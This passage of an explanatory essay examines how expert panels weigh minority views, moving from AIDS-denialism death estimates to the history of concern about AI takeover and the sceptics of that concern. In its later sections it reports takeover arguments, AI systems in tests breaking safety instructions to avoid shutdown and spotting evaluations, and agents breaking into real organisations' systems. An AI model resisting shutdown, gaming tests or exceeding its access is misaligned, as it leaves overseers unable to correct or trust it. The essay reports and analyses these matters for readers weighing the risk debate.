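In 1999, Mbeki announced that the antiretroviral AZT was toxic and that the government would not provide it. His government then restricted the use of another antiretroviral, nevirapine, which its manufacturer had offered free, and obstructed international grants. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) compared the treatment people received between 2000 and 2005 with what the country could reasonably have provided.

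For each year, they used this calculation:

lives lost = AIDS deaths × (feasible coverage − actual coverage).

Coverage means the share of people needing the drugs who got them. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that South Africa could have treated 5% in 2000 and 50% by 2005, as prices fell and foreign money arrived. In 2004, for example, there were 320,000 deaths, feasible coverage was 40% and actual coverage was about 10%. Multiplying the deaths by the gap in coverage gives 96,000 lives lost. The total for the six years is 334,300. At a conservative 6.7 extra years of life per patient, that is about 2.2 million years of life lost.

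They also estimated that 35,000 babies caught HIV from their mothers because the government had not rolled out nevirapine, which roughly halved transmission in a trial. That adds 1.6 million years of life lost, for a total of 3.8 million.

The estimate of 334,300 lives lost assumes that South Africa could have reached 50% coverage by 2005. It falls to 226,800 at 40% coverage and rises to 503,300 at 70%. The 50% assumption looks cautious, since Botswana reached 85% and Namibia 71%, though both have far fewer people to organise care for. According to AIDSTruth, Nicoli Nattrass estimated that the rest of South Africa could have prevented 343,000 deaths by matching the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy. Her estimate covers a different period, 1999 to 2007, so its closeness to 334,300 is partly a coincidence, but both methods put the losses in the hundreds of thousands.

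These figures measure the harm of the government's decisions, so they show how much damage a wrong minority view can do once a government acts on it. They don't measure the harm of giving dissidents a hearing. Mbeki had turned against AZT before the panel met, and Chigwedere and colleagues did not try to separate the panel's influence from his own convictions.

### How often the minority is right

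No one seems to have systematically counted how many minority positions turned out to be right or wrong. Hook calls cases in which a dismissed claim later proves correct "rare", but he gives no numbers, and he was rebutting a critic who thought science stifled dissent.

Counting how often dissenters turn out to be right would be hard. Almost every new claim starts as a minority position, so the list would have to include thousands of routine findings that colleagues accepted within months. The result would also depend on when the count was made. Biologists' enthusiasm for natural selection had faded by around 1900 and recovered only when they combined the theory with genetics, so a count made in 1900 might have counted Darwin as wrong.

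The choice of group would also change the answer. When Oswald Avery's team reported in 1944 that DNA carries genetic information, other microbiologists soon repeated the work on other bacteria. Some protein chemists objected, and most geneticists ignored the finding because they studied higher organisms and didn't know enough chemistry to judge it. The claim was therefore gaining ground in microbiology while it was still marginal in genetics.

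There is no single base rate for minority positions, meaning the share that turn out to be right, estimated before looking at the merits of any of them. Amateurs' claims to have refuted Einstein must have a rate close to zero. Positions that a fifth of the specialists in a subject hold after reading the evidence must be right much more often, though probably nobody knows how much more.

### Vickers's test for a lasting consensus

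The philosopher Peter Vickers (2022) argues in *What is future-proof science?*, the first chapter of his book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, that a scientific claim will last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact and their community is large, international and diverse. He says that no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned. His examples include the claims that humans evolved from fish and that the Milky Way is a spiral galaxy. He thinks outsiders should judge by the state of expert opinion and not weigh the evidence themselves, because experts only reach such agreement when there is "a huge mass of first-order scientific evidence".

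The claim that HIV causes AIDS almost certainly met the conditions by 2000, and Mbeki's advisers could have told him so without judging any virology papers. The rule is also consistent with the case of continental drift, which Vickers lists among the reversals that make people doubt science. Drift had serious defenders in South Africa and Britain, so opposition to it was never nearly unanimous internationally.

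The acid theory of ulcers is a harder test of the rule. Most doctors accepted it in 1980, but no one asked them whether they would call it an established fact. Defenders of the rule can reply that fewer than 95% must have thought so, and critics can't prove otherwise. The rule's perfect record therefore depends on historians' guesses about past opinion.

The record is also short, because large, international and diverse scientific communities are mostly a product of the last century. Many of the claims that qualify have therefore had only a few decades to be proved wrong. "Diverse" is also vague. Scientists of different nationalities may have trained on the same textbooks, and Vickers does not specify how diverse a community must be.

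Wrongful exclusion can also raise the share of researchers who agree without any new evidence, because doubters leave the field or journals stop publishing them. Vickers's demand for diversity partly guards against this, but an outsider who looks for consensus in the leading journals may be reading the same ones that excluded the dissenters.

The rule is still useful for questions like the shape of the Milky Way, but it does not help much with most disputes that reach an assessment panel, because it does not cover claims that only 80% of experts accept.

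### Why a panel may admit views that are mostly wrong

For positions outside Vickers's rule, a panel needs some test of merit, and even a good test will admit many wrong positions when few are right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a panel receives 100 minority positions, of which 2 are right. Its test passes 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. On average, the panel then admits 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 right positions and 98 × 0.10 = 9.8 wrong ones, so about 14% of the 11.4 it admits are right.

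In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of right positions that pass and *f* the share of wrong ones that pass, the proportion of admitted positions that are right is

*b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

The share of admitted positions that are right depends heavily on the base rate. If 20 of the 100 positions were right, the same test would admit 16 right positions and 8 wrong ones, so two thirds of those admitted would be right. If only 1 in 1,000 were right, the share would be under 1%.

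Including a position can still be sensible when the test has raised its chance of being right from 2% to only 14%. By the threshold worked out earlier, including it is worthwhile if wrongly leaving it out would do more than about six times as much harm as wrongly including it. That is easy to believe for a warning of a disaster that governments could still prevent, provided the panel gives the view a short passage and says that most experts reject it.

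A stricter test would admit fewer wrong positions but exclude more right ones. If it passed 40% of the right positions and 2% of the wrong ones, the panel would admit an average of 0.8 right positions and about 2 wrong ones, so 29% of the admitted positions would be right. The panel would miss an average of 1.2 of the 2 right positions, compared with 0.4 under the looser test.

Real panels don't know their *s* and *f*. A test based mainly on eminence would pass Duesberg, Pauling and Fleischmann. This suggests that *f* is high for such a test, but three notorious cases aren't enough to estimate it.

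### Why AI takeover is a different case

Neither side of the AI takeover dispute can claim a consensus of the kind Vickers describes. In 2017 Slate Star Codex judged that there was no scientific consensus in favour of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about advanced AI, and that it was no longer defensible to claim one against them. Since experts' estimates of existential catastrophe still range from about zero to 99%, no claim about its likelihood has close to 95% agreement.

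It is also unclear whose agreement would count. For the cause of AIDS, the relevant scientists were virologists, epidemiologists and doctors who treated the disease. AI takeover involves machine learning, computer security, economics and politics, and no profession covers all of these. The claim is also a forecast about systems more capable than today's, so no one can yet test it the way a trial tests a treatment. Tests of current models give some evidence, but experts disagree about how well it applies to later ones.

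It is therefore a mistake to compare a sceptic, or someone alarmed about takeover, to Duesberg in 2000. Duesberg was rejecting an explanation that had passed many tests, while both AI camps are predicting the results of tests that no one has run. The 2% base rate in the invented example suits isolated dissent from a settled field, so it would be a poor starting point for either camp. Where specialists divide into large groups, a view held by 30% of them may well have a much better than 2% chance of being right.

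## How concern about AI takeover left the margin

The fear that machines might take control of human affairs is older than the term "artificial intelligence". For decades few people took it seriously, and AI researchers who mentioned it usually dismissed it. By 2026 governments, a United Nations panel and the heads of the leading AI companies were discussing it. Groups of experts reported on it in 2009, 2016 and 2026, so readers can compare how they treated the same view as its following grew.

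### Early warnings

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a BBC radio talk, Alan Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control." *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of his texts from that year, in which he considered turning off the power "at strategic moments" and thought that people would feel humbled even if this worked. He did not think the danger was close. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, he expected such machines within the next thousand years, if they came at all.

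The statistician I. J. Good (1966), who had broken codes at Bletchley Park, gave the argument the form it still has. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and that one could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

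Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good* lists this forecast as wrong. Good's reasoning does not depend on the date, but the error was a fair reason to trust him less on timing.

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute in the United States. At first he wanted to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI, but within a few years he decided that it would probably be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to give it safe goals. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. Yudkowsky thought that a single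 AI project could improve itself so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world, while Hanson expected the gains to spread through the economy, as they had with earlier technologies. The institute later published the debate as a book.

Very little of this writing appeared where AI researchers normally published. A panel that searched the peer-reviewed literature in 2008 would have found Good's paper and a few book chapters and conference papers.

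### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, nearly all established AI researchers and none from the Singularity Institute. AAAI asked them to address the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties.

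One of the panel's three subgroups dealt with control. In the panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, its two chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), wrote that members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and that there was "overall skepticism" about it and about large-scale loss of control. Members still wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could judge how likely each version was. The subgroup also suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

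Horvitz and Selman did not give that explanation. They came closest when they remarked that AI researchers found their field's progress somewhat disappointing. They traced the worry to futurists, novels and films. The only futurist they named was Ray Kurzweil, who expected a wonderful outcome, so readers could not look up anyone who expected a terrible one. An academic volume reprinted the text three years later, still in its interim version, as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. Newspaper readers had got nearly the opposite message from the *New York Times* headline, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which the blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) reproduces.

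The panel discussed the idea and asked for research on it, so it did not exclude the view. Its mistake was to publish a verdict of "low likelihood" without an argument or a number. The phrase could mean one in ten or one in a million, and under the 2% threshold used earlier as an illustration, only the first would justify setting out the worried side's case.

Scepticism was easy to defend in 2009. Selman, one of the chairs, recalled about five years later in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that robots at the time "could not really see or hear anything". The warnings had come from outside AI, he wrote, and members had found them alarmist. He added that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. The field had not foreseen this because many researchers had given up on neural networks, the technique behind the advance.

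Horvitz also came to describe the findings differently. In a slide presentation, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) summed up the AAAI panel's findings on superintelligence as "differences" over the concern. The slide omitted the fact that the sceptics had prevailed.

### Bostrom, Ng and the AI100 report

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length academic case for concern about AI takeover. He argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any aim, however pointless. He also argued that almost any aim would give the system reasons to stay switched on, acquire resources and stop people from changing its goals, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. A system that understood its situation might behave well while it was weak and stop once it was strong, so good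 behaviour in tests would prove little. Critics mostly attacked the assumption that future AI would pursue goals so single-mindedly.

According to gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, a 2016 press article, Bostrom's ideas persuaded the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking to speak out. But Hawking had already co-signed a warning in the *Huffington Post* a few months before Bostrom's book appeared. One of his co-signatories was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, so the warnings no longer came only from outside AI.

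Russell argued that machines could be dangerous without being conscious or malicious. Engineers build a system to achieve an objective that people specify, and people are bad at specifying everything they care about. A capable enough system will pursue the objective as written and sacrifice whatever they forgot to mention. It will also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the objective while it is off. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to ask and to accept correction.

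Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher who had sat on the AAAI panel, gave the best-known reply in 2015. He said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that the problem is far away and that nothing useful can be done about it yet. Russell answered that when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on how distant the danger is. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

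Horvitz had meanwhile persuaded Stanford University to host AI100, a study of AI that would issue reports every five years for at least a century. His founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), listed loss of control among 18 topics. He asked whether it was possible, how it might happen and what research would help, and added that people's anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted."

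The first AI100 panel, which had 17 members, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks et al., 2016). The report covered only eight areas of life, such as transport and healthcare, in a typical North American city up to 2030. In the summary, the panel wrote that it "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind." In the overview, it went further and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible."

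The panel's claim about imminent threat was within its brief. That claim covers the period to 2030, and nothing has contradicted it yet. The claim about what is possible applies to any date, and the overview gives no argument for it. The panel's time limit kept the long-term case out of the report, but the panel still rejected that case.

Russell and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, both objected. According to gotcha!, Russell agreed that there was no imminent threat but did not accept the implied conclusion "that there is no long-term risk." Tegmark pointed out that some AI researchers thought the claim about superhuman robots was too pessimistic about the technology. Oren Etzioni, a panel member, said that "the fearmongering is not based on any data." He was right that the people who were worried had no data, but nobody had data showing that such machines were impossible either.

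Barbara Grosz, who chaired the committee that oversaw AI100, and Peter Stone, who chaired the panel, later explained the choice in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They wrote that the panel had deliberately given little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, because it wanted a sober assessment by people at the heart of the technology. This is the clearest exclusion in the history of the subject. The panel judged concern about AI takeover by its distance from the members' own opinions and did not answer Bostrom's or Russell's arguments.

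### From Hinton to the UN panel

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. The latest chatbots had impressed him, and he had come to suspect that digital systems learn better than brains do, since thousands of copies can pool what each one learns.

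Later that month Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The one-sentence statement gives no probability or reason, so a signature shows that the person thought the risk deserved attention, but not how likely they thought it was.

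In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do serious and even catastrophic harm, in part because of problems of control. The summit also led to the review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. In its first full edition, in January 2025, Bengio's team gave loss of control its own section. They wrote that the AI systems of the time were not capable of causing it, and that experts' opinions on whether it would happen in the coming years ranged from implausible to likely.

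The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, was blunter: "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards goals with little supervision, will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems were also getting better at recognising when they were being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

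The panel described the report as a "broad consensus", which does not commit each member to every point. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in the press release (United Nations, 2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. Neither he nor the panel gave odds in the release. The risk could be small even without reliable methods, if the systems turn out to be easy to manage or people give them little power.

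Within two weeks, AI agents had also escaped their limits outside the laboratory. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

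In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Many people saw Hubinger's post as a blunder or as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share offering.

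Coxon and Hubinger were well placed to see the technology, but their posts stated opinions, and similar opinions were already public. The main change was the size of the audience. Hinton had estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly."

### What moved opinion, and what counts as evidence

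An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if the claim is true) / P(observation if the claim is false).

Suppose someone gives AI takeover a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. An observation that is twice as likely if takeover is coming as if it isn't makes the odds 2 to 19, or about 10%. An observation that is equally likely either way leaves the estimate at 5%, however many people hear about it.

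Good's argument was in print for almost half a century before Bostrom's book, but it persuaded few AI researchers. Many may not have come across it, and an argument can rightly change the mind of someone who meets it for the first time. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps the arguments convince those who read them, or perhaps people who are already worried go looking for arguments. This correlation can't distinguish between the two explanations.

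Gains in capability seem to have changed more minds within the field, since both Selman and Hinton gave them as their reason. These gains are strong evidence about how soon powerful AI could arrive. They also removed two grounds for scepticism, the disappointing progress of 2009 and the absence of general-purpose systems in 2016. They are weaker evidence about whether people could control powerful AI, because the same gains would occur if it stayed obedient.

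Tests in which AI systems disobey, and July's break-ins, bear more directly on whether such systems can be controlled. But careless test design would produce some of the same behaviour in systems that are easy to control, so this may not be strong evidence that AI is hard to control.

When eminent researchers come to worry about AI takeover, that is some evidence for outsiders, who can't judge the systems themselves. Hinton also had little to gain by condemning his life's work. But he changed his mind because of capability gains that everyone else has seen too. If the person in the example has already gone from 5% to about 10% because of those gains, and then doubles the odds again because of Hinton, they reach about 17% by counting much of the same evidence twice.

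Money is a poor guide to whether the danger is real. Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, and other donors have since given much more. They could have done so even if there were no danger, so the number of institutes and papers they funded is not evidence, though a paper's results may be. Commercial interests are also mixed. Talk of extinction can advertise a company's product, as Hubinger's critics suspected, but it can also frighten investors and invite regulation.

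Institutions often repeat the judgement of the same few people. Bengio signed the 2023 statement, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, so treating these as three independent endorsements partly counts him three times. The panels behind the sceptical reports also overlapped. Five of the 17 people on the panel for the 2016 AI100 report, including its chair, had been on the panel for the 2009 AAAI report, as had four of the seven members of the AI100 standing committee. The agreement between the two reports therefore added little to the case for scepticism.

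### Acceptance and vindication

A view gains acceptance when more members of some group believe it or think it deserves attention, but it is vindicated only when evidence or events show it was right. Concern about AI takeover has clearly gained acceptance, though less than the headlines of September 2026 might suggest. In the 2025 survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part, so the percentages are rough.

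It is harder to judge whether the worried side was right, because it made several claims. One was that broadly capable machines might arrive within decades. That looks much more plausible now than it did in 2018, when Grosz and Stone still called general-purpose AI science fiction. By 2026 general-purpose systems were the UN panel's main subject. Another claim was that controlling such machines would be a hard technical problem, and the panel's finding supports that. The central claim, that AI systems will or probably will take lasting control, remains unconfirmed.

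Concern about AI takeover may never be confirmed in a way that an assessor can use, because a takeover would settle the matter too late. If governments take precautions and nothing happens, worried people will credit the precautions and sceptics will conclude that there was never much danger. People still argue this way about the millennium bug, the software fault that programmers spent years fixing before 2000. An assessor can get further by asking both sides for predictions about the next few years, such as whether control methods that work on one generation of models will fail on the next.

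Concern about AI takeover gained acceptance between 2009 and 2026, but this does not show that the sceptics were wrong, because acceptance can grow even if the true chance of a takeover stays the same. Nothing since 2009 has settled whether people will keep control. A panel that overlooked this today might leave out the remaining sceptics in the mistaken belief that events had refuted them.

In 2016 the AI100 panel had serious arguments from Bostrom and Russell available to it, and no good grounds for putting the chance that they were right below 2%. That criticism holds whether or not a takeover ever happens.

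## Choosing the authors: are sceptics of catastrophic risk left out?

A panel's first decision is whom to invite. The AI100 panel of 2016 dismissed concern about AI takeover because it was too far from the members' own beliefs. Some researchers now complain of the opposite problem, that assessments of AI risk neglect sceptics of catastrophic risk. Whether the complaint is fair depends on how common the sceptical view is, what the sceptics argue and whether panels include them.

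### The same view in different groups

In February 2026, before a private summit on existential risk, 59 people whom the organisers described as leaders and thinkers in the field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25%, and nobody answered below 5%. The organisers warned that such a group probably leans towards people who already take the danger seriously.

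AI researchers in general are less worried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Their median answer to a similar question that gave no date was 5%. Someone who put the risk at 5% would therefore have been a typical researcher in that survey but among the most sceptical people at the summit. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the median answer before anyone spoke was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

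Researchers' estimates have also risen. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, reports a median of 10% in a newer round of the AI Impacts survey, answered in December 2024. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more. In 2023 the share at 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording. An estimate of at least 10% has thus gone from a minority position on most versions of the question to a bare majority. The summit's typical estimate is still a minority position among researchers, though a large one.

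### Why the surveys are hard to compare

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London (UCL) survey, seems to show something quite different. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 replies. The team sorted the answers to an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6% of answers, and only 3.4% were classed as existential risk.

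This does not contradict AI Impacts, because the UCL team asked for people's greatest worry and AI Impacts asked for a probability. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried most about disinformation, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and the UCL team would report that nobody's main worry was extinction. Small shares are also normal when people can name anything. Only 4.5% named bias and 4.0% privacy, but that doesn't mean researchers think these unimportant.

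The 3.4% also depends on the team's categories, which counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding all three gives 8.4%, about the same as misinformation, though the true total may be lower because one answer could fall into as many as three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

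The probability surveys are also hard to compare. The summit's question covered the period up to 2100, while the AI Impacts question had no end date. A longer period can only raise the probability, so the gap between the two groups is probably wider than the difference between 25% and 5%. People also read "disempowerment" differently. One respondent at the summit put extinction below 10%, thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that it might not be bad.

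According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, random groups of respondents in 2023 saw slightly different versions of the extinction question, and the medians were 5% or 10%. The higher figure came from a version limited to people losing control of AI, which is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be likelier than all the ways together. A difference of five points between two surveys may therefore reflect only the wording. An assessor who quotes any of these numbers should also quote the question and name the group surveyed.

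### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He thinks that today's leading systems are the wrong kind of machine to become dangerous. A large language model writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and LeCun argues that its errors pile up. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability

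(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* at 1% and an answer of 500 tokens, that is less than 1%.

He also thinks text holds too little information about the physical world. By his estimate, a large model trains on roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, while a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much. In his view, a machine trained only on text will not learn to plan in the physical world.

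LeCun does expect machines to surpass people eventually, using other designs that learn how the world behaves and plan ahead. He proposes giving such a machine an objective to pursue within built-in guardrails. He says the wish to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, not from intelligence, so a machine would not have it by default. He compares the demand to solve safety now to asking for safe jet airliners before anyone had built a jet engine.

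The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but a model that checks its work can correct some of them. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. That would be surprising if errors accumulated as the formula assumes.

LeCun's wider doubt about current methods has more support. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. The survey predates the gains of the past year and a half, so members may have changed their minds.

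Neither argument about language models rules out a takeover, because LeCun thinks other designs will succeed. His optimism therefore depends on the guardrails. Russell's objection that people are bad at writing down everything they care about applies directly to them. LeCun answers that engineers will correct the mistakes as they appear, as they did with aircraft. So the two disagree about whether the early mistakes will be small enough to recover from.

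### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in 2025. They count electricity as a normal technology, and they expect AI to change a great deal over decades while people remain in control of it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might follow human-level AI, understates their view when it describes the expected impact as "no larger than the internet or smartphones".

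Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where errors are dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, since a clever system can do great harm only if it has the means. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips destroys the world for raw materials. They reply that a system that took instructions so literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They would keep control of AI with familiar methods, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies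 because they think concentration makes society more fragile.

In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they stressed that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. Two months later, they and the *AI 2027* forecasters published a list of beliefs they share. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. Both sides accepted that nobody has solved misalignment, and that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still disagree mainly about whether it will arrive soon, and whether people will give AI systems authority before testing them properly. July's break-ins are some evidence that companies under competitive pressure are less careful than the essay assumes, although better computer security might have prevented the break-ins.

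### Extinction talk as a distraction

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after a disputed departure from Google. She, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to the way people discuss AI takeover. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in training the largest models, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied that it dwelt on imaginary digital minds and ignored harm companies were already doing. They pointed to exploited workers, the mass taking of people's data and a flood of synthetic media, and wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data.

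In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna argue that people who promise paradise from AI and people who fear extinction share the false premise that AI systems have minds or soon will. In their account, language models produce plausible text without understanding it. They say extinction talk makes the product look more powerful than it is and moves the blame from companies to machines. Gebru argues that engineers test a product against a stated purpose, so nobody can test a system that is supposed to do everything.

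Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made participants worry more about catastrophe, but no less about immediate harms. But governments have limited time and money, so one subject might still crowd out the other in policymaking. The risk could also be real even if talking about it distracts people, so a panel has to judge the claim about minds separately. Russell thinks a machine can be dangerous without having a mind.

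Other sceptics say the question itself makes no sense. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's figure of over 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted answering the AI Impacts survey. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. AI Impacts accepts that the estimates are rough, but replies that governments already act on guesses when they choose to rush or regulate a technology.

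### Who sits on the two main panels

For *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The contributing experts had full discretion over the content. The senior advisers include Hinton and Russell, but also Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects modest economic gains from AI. LeCun, Gebru, Bender and Hanna are not among them. Advisers can comment on a draft without deciding its wording, so being an adviser does not prove influence. Still, the claim that this report shuts sceptics out is false as it stands, since Narayanan, one of the best-known sceptics, advised on it.

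None of the sceptics whose arguments appear above is among the forty members of the UN panel. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to an open call, and the UN weighed their expertise along with discipline, gender and geography. It allowed at most two members of any nationality. Opinions on catastrophic risk were not among the stated criteria, and the FAQ does not name unsuccessful applicants, so outsiders can't tell whether any leading sceptic applied. With so few places per country, the absence of a handful of sceptics, most of whom work in the United States, is weak evidence of bias.

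The panel's members are more varied than the fame of its co-chair Bengio suggests. Sonia Livingstone studies children's lives online, and Aleksandra Korolova studies privacy and discrimination by algorithms, subjects close to Gebru's. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* lists researchers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The members' fields and employers don't show what they think about AI takeover, and neither panel has published its members' estimates of that risk.

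Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of the panel's most prominent members. They want the panel to explain how it chose and ranked its topics, but don't question the members' integrity. Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she has some stake in the matter.

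The report only partly supports their criticisms. Six of the eight headings in its main evidence chapter concern matters such as market concentration, neglected languages and human rights, so it does cover present harms. Their complaint that it smooths over disagreement is stronger. The panel does present conflicting evidence on jobs, citing American data that show losses among young workers and Danish data that show almost no effect. But its executive summary states that reliable methods of control are lacking and gives no sceptic's reply. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept that statement but deny that much follows from it, and a minister who read only the summary would not learn of this objection.

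The *International AI Safety Report* has done better on this point. Its 2025 edition gave the range of experts' opinions on loss of control, but readers cannot learn from a range alone why some experts find the idea implausible.

Defenders of the panels also point out that sceptics have plenty of influence elsewhere. LeCun ran research at one of the largest AI companies. US Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote on the UN panel's appointment, and that delegates heard an objection that the panel's mandate went too far. This is a good answer to the claim that LeCun has been silenced, but a weaker one for Gebru, Bender and Hanna, who oppose the big companies and have no such allies in Washington.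 And a government's dislike of regulation is no substitute for an accurate account of the sceptics' reasons.

### Dietterich and the AI Impacts survey

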